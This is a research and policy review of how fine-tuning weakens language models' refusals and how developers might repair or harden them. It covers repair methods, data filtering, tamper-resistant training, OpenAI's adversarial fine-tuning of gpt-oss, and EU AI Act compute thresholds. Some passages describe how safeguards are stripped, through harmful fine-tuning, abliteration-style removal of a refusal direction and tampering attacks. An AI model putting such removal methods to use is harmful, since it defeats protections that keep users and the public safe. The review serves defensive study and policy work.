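The simplest protection during training is to mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the dataset. The method Lisa does this by alternating between safety examples and the fine-tuner's own data. Goel and colleagues tested it under extreme conditions, with only 300 harmful examples as the fine-tuning data. The models answered about 97% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and between 63% and 69% with Lisa, so they were still very unsafe.

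Their own method, adaptive regularisation, penalises the model for moving away from the original. Before training, the fine-tuner runs the original model over the dataset and stores the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. The fine-tuner also gives each example a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, using either the detector described above or a separate judge model. Training then minimises

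$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

The task term is the sum that ordinary fine-tuning minimises. The drift term compares the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to each possible next word *v*:

$$L_{\text{drift}} = \sum_v P_{\text{original}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(v)}{P_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

The drift term is zero if the two models agree, and about 0.37 if the original model would open with a refusal 90% of the time and the new one does so 50% of the time. For an example with a risk score of 1, the drift term gets 90% of the weight, so the model learns almost nothing from the example. For an example with a score of 0, it gets 10%, and the model learns nearly as usual.

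This works well against harmful data. Models trained on the 300 harmful examples answered 2% to 9% of harmful requests, and those trained on the mixture with 1% harmful examples answered 3% to 5%. The loss in quality was small. On average across all the mixtures, an AI judge preferred the models' everyday answers to a reference answer 69% of the time, compared with 71% after ordinary fine-tuning.

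Accidental damage is a different test. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: original | After ordinary fine-tuning | With adaptive penalty | Maths score: original | After ordinary fine-tuning | With adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
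| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

On average, the penalty prevented only about half of the damage. It protected both Llama models but did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen model. This is probably because maths problems look safe, so the risk score stays low and the penalty falls to its minimum. The method is weakest on data that looks safe, which is where an honest fine-tuner needs it.

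The maths scores are hard to interpret because four of the five models got worse at maths after being trained on it. No sensible developer would have released those models. The penalty may have beaten ordinary fine-tuning only because it kept the models closer to the originals, which were better at maths.

A fixed penalty on the first few words of each answer did nearly as well in most cases and needs no risk scores. After maths training, the same five models answered 12% of harmful requests on average with the fixed penalty, compared with 9.5% with the adaptive version and 16% with ordinary fine-tuning. The simpler method may be the better choice for a small team, although it made the smaller Qwen model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did.

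The extra time is small. The version with the detector took no longer than ordinary training, and the version with a judge model took 17.5% longer. At $1.50 an hour, a ten-hour run would cost about $17.60 with the judge instead of $15. Memory is a bigger problem, because keeping the original model loaded alongside the one being trained doubles the requirement. Storing the original model's predictions in advance avoids this, but they take up about 74 GB for 300 long examples and would take up about 2.5 TB for 10,000 examples of the same length. With low-rank training, the original weights are already in memory, so a fine-tuner could instead switch off the add-on and run the model a second time at each step. This is slower but avoids both the extra copy and the storage.

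### Adding safety back to the weights

A fine-tuner who has already finished training can correct the weights by arithmetic. RESTA, a method from 2024, uses the formula

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + a\,(W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}})$$

The aligned weights are those of the original chat model. To get the unaligned weights, the fine-tuner trains a copy of that model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The difference between the two sets of weights approximates what safety training contributed, and *a* sets how much of that difference to add back. The table shows the calculation for three invented weights with *a* = 0.5.

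| Weight | Aligned | Unaligned | Difference | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Third | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The repair moves the first weight most of the way back to its safe value and barely changes the second, which has little to do with safety. If fine-tuning raised the third weight to 0.35 because answering medical questions requires that value, the repair undoes part of the medical training, since the formula doesn't account for why a weight changed.

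Results vary by subject. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, tried RESTA on models fine-tuned for coding and for medicine. It cut the share of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% for coding, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% for medicine. Someone who repaired a medical chatbot this way without testing it again would have made it almost three times as likely to give an unsafe answer. (The coding figure may overstate the damage done by fine-tuning, because the researchers' setting includes models trained directly from raw weights, which never learned to refuse.)

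Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, designed EnchTable to reduce this interference. It has two stages. The first extracts a cleaner safety difference by training a linear approximation of the model:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta$$

Here *f* is the model's output for input *x*, θ₀ is its starting weights and Δ is a change to them. In this approximation, the effects of two changes add up, so a safety change found this way should disturb a medical change less. The second stage merges the safety change into the fine-tuned model, scaling it first coarsely, then more finely, to limit the conflict with the task.

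On medical questions, EnchTable produced 0.2% unsafe answers and scored 0.738 on the task, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method. Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on three model architectures in coding, maths and medicine, and report that it adds no significant overhead. The fine-tuner needs the model as it was before fine-tuning and a well-aligned model of the same architecture. The training data isn't needed, so a company could repair a model it had downloaded from a stranger.

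### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi avoid making an unsafe copy. They run the original chat model on roughly 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state at the end of each one. In each layer, they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction *v* associated with recognising and refusing harmful requests. The patch to each chosen weight matrix *W* is

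$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

For the small models, λ is 0.2. If the original matrix contributes 0.5 along the direction *v* for some input, the patch adds 0.1 along *v* and nothing in any other direction. People who make "abliterated" models use similar mathematics to remove such a direction. The researchers calculate the patch once for each base model and add it to any derivative of that model. Extracting the directions for a model of one to two billion parameters took one or two minutes on a single V100, an old data-centre processor. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about five cents.

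In January 2026, the researchers collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models from Hugging Face. They kept about 1,300 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and had an AI judge check what each description documented. Only 147 described any safety measure or intention. The researchers then chose models by hand for variety. Their main sample has nine Llama-3.2-1B models and five Qwen3-1.7B models. Three of these are official releases used for reference, so only eleven are other people's fine-tunes. They also tried the patch on four derivatives of each of two larger models.

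The table gives average scores out of 100. A higher safety score means a model answers fewer harmful requests, and a higher acceptance score means it answers more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The Llama-3.2-1B average includes Meta's raw model.

| Base model | Safety: original | Fine-tuned | Patched | Acceptance: original | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
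| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The patch raised safety in every model family, usually above the level of the original model. It also made the models refuse more harmless questions. The side effects were greatest in the largest model, where acceptance of such questions fell by 7.6 points and general knowledge by 2.5. The small Qwen derivatives already refused too much, and the patch made this slightly worse.

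The patch also harmed some models, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives scored worse overall after the patch, including one fine-tuned for coding.

The gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three AI judges graded the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For the small models, using a single judge could turn the gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi also found answers whose grade changed from compliance to refusal even though the text began almost identically. They fitted the direction and scored the patch on different prompts from the same benchmarks, so the patch may do less against unfamiliar kinds of request. An improvement of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model became safer.

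### How a repair can hide excessive refusals

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. One version of the patch, which applied a single direction to every layer at full strength, raised the small Qwen models' score against hacking requests from 60.1 to 86.8, but their acceptance of harmless questions that sounded risky fell from 26.3 to 4.6. A start-up that ran only the refusal test would have seen the improvement and shipped a chatbot that refused nearly all such questions.

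SafetyLock, an existing method that adjusts a model's internal state while it answers, had a milder version of the same fault. When Han and Takahashi ran it on the eight Llama derivatives, safety rose by 5.8 points but acceptance fell by 13.8. RESTA improved safety by about the same amount and slightly raised acceptance, so RESTA, which is older and simpler, may be the better choice for a public-facing product built on these models.

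The choice of harmless prompts also affects the result. The researchers originally built the direction using harmless questions that sound dangerous, along with general-knowledge questions. For one Llama derivative, acceptance fell by 4.8 points with these prompts but rose by 1.2 points when ordinary instructions from Alpaca replaced them.

Goel and colleagues measured harmful answers, maths and the quality of everyday answers, but not refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a fine-tuner using their method would have to check that separately. The three public question sets that Han and Takahashi used for this check contain 2,137 prompts, and testing both the original and the repaired model on them would cost about as much as the $13 refusal test. Someone would still have to read a sample of the answers, and a clinic would want to add harmless questions of its own, such as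 how much paracetamol is dangerous.

### What a hobbyist could use today

The software is less ready than the low computing costs suggest.

| Method | Extra computing | What the fine-tuner needs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | Up to 17.5% more training time and about twice the memory | The original chat model, and either labelled harmful examples or a judge model | An anonymous link in the paper |
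| RESTA | One extra fine-tuning run for each base model | The original chat model and a copy made unsafe on purpose | The developers have released the harmful training data |
| EnchTable | Small, according to its developers | The model before fine-tuning and an aligned model of the same architecture | Public on GitHub |
| Safety Direction Adapter | One or two minutes for each small base model | The original chat model and about 6,000 prompts | Promised if a journal or conference accepts the paper |

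EnchTable is the easiest of the recent methods to try because its code is public, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep it working as new models appear. Han and Takahashi plan to release their directions in stages after checking for misuse, because someone could reverse the sign and use them to weaken refusals. This precaution is reasonable, but it may keep the directions from the hobbyists who could use them most easily.

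A hobbyist who can program could apply RESTA with a few lines of code, but would first have to make a model that helps with crimes and keep it off the internet. The fixed penalty on opening words doesn't require such a model, but it does require changing the training program. Someone who fine-tunes through a menu could use neither without help, and for them, training less aggressively and testing again is more realistic than any of these repairs.

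These methods also have not been shown to work on the largest models. Goel and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters and Han and Takahashi up to 27 billion, whereas some open-weight models have hundreds of billions. This matters little to hobbyists, who mostly use small models. But a start-up building on a large model would be relying on a method unproven at that scale, and the 27-billion-parameter results suggest that the repaired model may refuse more customers than a smaller one would.

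Repair does have one advantage over a filter for people who publish their models. If a hobbyist merges a correction into the weights before uploading them, everyone who uses the model gets it by default.

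## Whether built-in protections survive fine-tuning

The case for placing duties on original developers depends heavily on whether they can build protections that last through further training. If they could, thousands of small fine-tuners would have much less to test and repair. Researchers have come closest with dangerous scientific knowledge, which a developer can keep out of a model from the beginning. They have had far less success with refusals, the protection that ordinary fine-tuning weakens.

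### Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer can start protecting a model during pretraining, the model's original training on general text, by filtering out documents about a dangerous subject.

Unlearning begins with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and trains it to stop using it. One method, circuit breaking, compares the model's internal state *h* for a text before and after the change. In simplified form, it minimises

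$$L = a\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert + b\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{harm}}),\, h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{harm}}))\big)$$

The first term preserves how the model handles harmless text. The cosine in the second term is 1 when the old and new states for a harmful text point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes the cosine toward 0, which disrupts the model's earlier processing of such text. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms.

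In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the model would stay safe afterwards. The general idea is to minimise

$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safety}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

θ stands for the weights the developer will release, *A*(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, and λ for how much the developer cares about the result. This training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run the attack repeatedly. It also protects best against the attacks the developer thought of, and Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks. The two approaches overlap, since some unlearning methods also simulate attempts to bring the knowledge back.

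### Counting steps, data and money

Researchers measure durability by trying to undo a protection and recording how much training that takes. If *s*(*t*) is the model's score on a test of the unwanted behaviour after *t* steps of further training, and *s*\* is the score at which the protection counts as lost, durability against one attack is

$$T = \min\{\,t : s(t) \ge s^*\,\}$$

How well built-in protections resist a determined opponent depends on the smallest *T* across all the attacks that person might try, and no test can cover them all.

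A step is one update to the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples. Batch sizes vary, so 300 steps could mean 4,800 examples with batches of 16 or 19,200 with batches of 64. Careful studies therefore also report the number of examples or tokens, and some report the computing time.

Estimates of how long built-in protections last also depend on who tests them. According to Casper and colleagues, people who invent defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds at the lower end. Still, several hundred steps is very little. The fine-tuning runs in Paramkusham's study used roughly 9,500 to 15,000 medical questions, and a single pass in batches of 16 would take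 between 600 and 940 steps. Data chosen to break a protection does more damage per step than medical questions do, but an ordinary small project already runs for about as many steps as the best defences lasted.

### A model that never read about bioweapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted the models to lack facts about virology, genetic engineering and biological weapons that are harmless in themselves but related to making such a weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, they used versions that are harder to pass by guessing.

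Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, which another model had drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to discard. The classifier used 0.83% of the computing that training the model required. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 data-centre processors, which would cost about $8,600 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

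The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced removals there to about 5%. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and saw no loss in abilities unrelated to the filtered subject.

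The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using the same 24,000 documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best protections they had added after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, to imitate an organisation adapting a model for an innocent purpose. The filtered models' scores on the bioweapons questions did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking soon regained the knowledge.

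The second experiment matters more for small fine-tuners because it shows that a developer can remove a danger in a way that honest fine-tuning doesn't reverse. But the developer has to filter the data before pretraining. The filter can't help anyone who builds on a model already released without it, and a developer that regretted leaving the material in would have to train a new model.

The researchers also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the final phase of training. This worked poorly and often raised the filtered models' scores.

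### What filtering left unprotected

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at this, as intended, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers used more than one kind of attack at once. This weakness matters more as fine-tuners connect models to search tools. But anyone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little in those cases.

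The models were also unlike the ones people fine-tune. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered version scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, where guessing would give 25%. They also never turned the models into chatbots, so the experiment could not show whether filtering protects refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content more generally, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. That team and one other also found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against harms that depend on specific knowledge than against harms that depend on a model's inclinations. A model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory procedure, but it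 needs no rare facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. Almost everything it has read about persuasion would help it write a fraudulent email, and a developer can't filter out all of that.

The amount of resistance is also uncertain. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear in short runs of 293 updates, repeated with three random seeds. They limit that conclusion to those runs.

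Even on the original figures, 10,000 steps takes little computing. Each of the researchers' attempts took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at the price assumed above. They argue that the data would be harder to get than the computing, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. This is plausible for biological weapons but not for ordinary refusals, which Qi and colleagues removed with ten examples.

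### Protections added after pretraining

Because most base models have already been trained on nearly everything, many researchers have tried to protect them afterward. One method, TAR (2024), trains the model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was hard to run reliably, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues report more generally that when a method does withstand repeated fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency.

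The broadest recent comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR. The study scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. It counted a modification as successful only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because an incompetent model may agree to everything and still be little use to a criminal. For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a harm score above 0.74 within that limit.

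Hossain and colleagues found signs that the safety-trained chat version and the raw version of the same model differ in how well they resist tampering, but the difference ran in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3. A fine-tuner choosing a base model from these families could not tell from the amount of safety training which would hold up better.

Newer methods reportedly work much better. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that its defence kept harmful answers at their original level after hostile fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. That would be a large advance, but it is the developers' own result. Outside testing has often weakened such claims, so a regulator should not rely on this one until other teams have tried and failed to break the defence.

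Few developers describe using any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight text models, as they stood in October 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, though some gave it only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Alibaba's report on Qwen3, the family that many small fine-tuners start from, contained one to three sentences about safe data and nothing about how the model behaves after tampering. Companies may have taken measures that their reports leave out, and some have done more since. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, but the company later published the framework with Concordia AI that calls for most of them.

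Casper and O'Brien were lead researchers on both the survey of open problems and *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey's favourable view of filtering is partly a view of their own work. But the survey also reports that while filtering entire scientific fields seems to last, filtering for simple tendencies or narrow scientific topics does not.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also assume that its protections will fail and measure the risk that would remain. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using the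 training methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first made modest adjustments to remove the model's refusals, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

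| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | Three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking | Lower on every test with a measurable difference | Not compared |

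Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use a web browser better. It improved the hacking scores much less. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and training it on 264 competition puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of the model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

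OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. This finding contributed to the decision to release the original model. The reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, even after an expensive effort to improve them. Its refusals contributed almost nothing because the testers had already removed them.

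The test also suggested that filtering can fail. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the same cut. One likely explanation is that a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain, whereas O'Brien and colleagues discarded everything their list flagged. If a law required developers to filter but not to test the result, developers could comply with a filter that did nothing useful.

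Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. They warn that judging each release only against what is already available could let risk rise gradually. OpenAI wanted to release the model, which is a reason for caution, though it counts in the company's favour that it involved an outside group and published unflattering results. Above all, the finding applies to one model from August 2025. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, and each would need its own test. When Casper and colleagues did their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had published such tests before release.

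### Accidents, deliberate removal and new skills

If the Wikipedia experiment is any guide, a tutoring company that fine-tunes a base model on homework questions is unlikely to restore the dangerous biology knowledge that the developer filtered out. But its chatbot could still start answering requests for help with fraud or harassment, because the protection against those is a learned habit of refusing, and filtering out a few catastrophic subjects doesn't protect that habit. The company would still need to run a refusal test, which is cheap, but not the specialist test for dangerous knowledge, which it could not have afforded.

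Protections added after pretraining could in principle help more with accidents than with attacks, since harmless fine-tuning is gentler than an attack. There is little evidence on this. Circuit breaking failed under harmless fine-tuning in the biology experiment, but that experiment tested suppressed knowledge, not refusals. *TamperBench* includes harmless fine-tuning among its nine modifications, so a developer could use it to check whether refusals survive. However, its headline figure is the worst score from any modification, so a defence that scores badly might still prevent most accidental damage. A defence that survived harmless fine-tuning would be well worth having for small fine-tuners, even if it failed under attack.

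Protections hold up much less well against people who remove them on purpose. Casper and colleagues write that safeguards on any model can be undone with enough data and training, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome. Removing refusals currently takes almost no effort. To teach a model something it never knew, an attacker would have to find good data. In a field such as biological weapons, that might put off people without expertise, but it would be unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

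The third worry is that an honest fine-tuner adds a dangerous skill by accident. Filtering cannot prevent this if the fine-tuner's own data contain the missing knowledge. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need to understand the same weaknesses that attackers exploit, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The gpt-oss test is more useful here. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively before release, and a costly further effort barely improved its hacking. A small security firm that fine-tuned the same model on its clients' code would probably add little that OpenAI had not already measured. The firm could not have run that test itself, because the test's assumed cost is more than a ten-person start-up spends in a year. The benefit to the firm depends on the developer publishing the results and on the firm using methods similar to those the developer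 tried.

### Whether durable protections get in honest people's way

If filtering makes a model hard to teach about viruses, it presumably does so for a vaccine start-up fine-tuning on virology papers as well as for an attacker, at least for the material on the filter's list. O'Brien and colleagues found no general loss of ability, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their test of ordinary biology because those subjects overlapped too much with what they had measured as dangerous. Their result therefore cannot reassure developers working in those subjects, who are the most likely to notice a loss.

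The start-up could get around it by giving the model the relevant papers to read with each question, which the filtered models handled well. A company that hosts its model could also give only trusted customers access to a library of sensitive material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This would not work for an open-weight model, since nobody controls who uses it.

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training risk making a model worse at everything, including the fine-tuner's task. A general-knowledge score, such as the one Hossain and colleagues used, can detect a general loss of ability, but it can't show whether a law firm could still teach the model to summarise contracts as well as it could teach an undefended one. To find out, a developer would have to fine-tune both versions on the same few ordinary tasks and publish the difference, which would cost little compared with training the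 base model. Without that comparison, small fine-tuners may choose a less protected model that learns faster.

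## Exempting small fine-tuners: thresholds by compute, size, commerce and reach

Built-in protections rarely keep a model's refusals intact through fine-tuning, so someone has to test the modified model. A law that gives this duty to fine-tuners has to define which of them it covers, because otherwise it would apply even to hobbyists who upload a model. Lawmakers usually do this with a threshold based on how much computing the fine-tuning used, how large the fine-tuner's organisation is, whether the activity is commercial, or how many people use the result.

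Williams and colleagues propose that any such criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game, and not so broad that it covers people whose changes are harmless. The table rates the four kinds of threshold on these tests.

| Threshold | Tracks risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Spares the harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for fine-tuning | Hardly at all for lost refusals, somewhat for new capabilities | Fairly | No | Yes |
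| Size of the organisation | No | Yes | Only if the law counts parent companies | Only if they are small |
| Commercial activity | Yes for paying customers, no for free uploads | Usually | Partly | Hobbyists yes, start-ups no |
| Number of users or downloads | Partly | No | No | No |

### One third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Computing is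 measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Many fine-tuners don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third rule. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. 10²³ is the level of training compute above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, and 10²⁵ is the level above which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities and so poses systemic risk.

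The guidelines give an approximate formula for the compute used to train many language models:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, counted again each time the model goes through them. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model of eight billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens and goes through them three times. That makes 15 million tokens, so

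$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{7}) = 7.2 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The lower fallback, a third of 10²³ FLOP, is about 46,000 times what the start-up used. The gap would be wider if the start-up knew how the original developer had trained the model. Two of the example models in the guidelines were trained on 36 trillion tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 800,000 times what the start-up used. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so to cross the threshold a fine-tuner would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

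The guidelines assume that an H100 data-centre processor runs at half its peak speed, or about 490 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the start-up's run takes 24 minutes. Reaching the lower fallback would take one processor more than two years and cost about $56,000 at $3 an hour. Reaching the higher one would cost about $5.6 million at the same price. A low-rank run would need somewhat less compute than the formula gives, because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

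The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion for treating a fine-tuner as a provider, and calls the criterion forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, it writes that fine-tuners become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

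### Why compute misses lost refusals

Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with a run 46,000 times below the threshold, using a hundredth of the start-up's examples. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Two of their low-rank runs used roughly the same compute, but one badly weakened a Llama model and the other barely changed a Qwen one, so no compute threshold could separate them.

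The Commission reasons that a modification on this scale will probably change what a model can do, will have used a lot of new data that copyright holders may care about, and could change systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. These are good reasons to treat someone who uses a third as much compute as the original training as a developer, but they have little to do with a tutoring company whose chatbot has started to answer requests for help with fraud. The threshold is high even for catching new capabilities, since fine-tuning can bring large gains for less than 1% of the original training cost.

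The threshold is relative to the original model because training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. The European Commission wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. This approach is fair to fine-tuners, but the fixed fallback makes it less fair. For the eight-billion-parameter model above, the fallback is about 17 times lower than a third of the compute actually used to train it. Fine-tuners who don't know the original model's compute face a stricter limit than those who do, through no fault of their own. Hardly any small team will come near either limit, but a mid-sized company doing heavy retraining could be affected. Original developers could spare it the stricter limit by publishing their compute.

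The measure also has gaps that a company could exploit. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines leave open whether several smaller modifications by the same fine-tuner add up. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total in case they do. Generated training data creates another gap. For models that pose systemic risk, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total unless the data is publicly accessible. For other models, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts, so a company could use a lot of compute to generate excellent training data without moving closer to the threshold.

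Hobbyists often merge existing derivatives by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. For systemic-risk purposes, however, the guidelines add up the compute that went into the models being combined. A hobbyist who merged two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore have a model counted as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether this inherited compute also counts towards the one-third test. The Act was hardly meant to treat such a hobbyist as a provider, but the Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence.

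Compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming does not count toward the threshold, so no amount of testing can turn a fine-tuner into a provider.

### What changes at the threshold

A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold must document the modification, keep a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. A fine-tuner outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and protect it against cyberattack.

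The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Below the threshold, it is unclear who has to document the change. Orrick reads the Act as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, even though it did not make the change and has no right under the Act to information from the fine-tuner. If nobody updates the documentation, companies that build on the derivative will have a description of a model with different weaknesses. Orrick also thinks that a fine-tuner who releases the model under its own name or trademark may become the provider regardless of compute. Since people normally give a derivative its own name, that would cover a large share of fine-tuners, which is hard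 to reconcile with the Commission's view that most of them are exempt.

Orrick advises original developers to fill the gap by contract, for example by requiring fine-tuners to report their changes, accept audits and pay any fines they cause. These terms would burden a two-person company much more than a refusal test. The developer of an open model could also lose its own exemption by imposing them, because a licence that restricts modification no longer counts as open source.

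Hosted fine-tuning may be simpler. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. A customer who uploads a dataset and never sees the weights might therefore not count as the modifier. The duties would then stay with the company that ran the training, which is also the only party able to repair the weights. This would suit the small customer.

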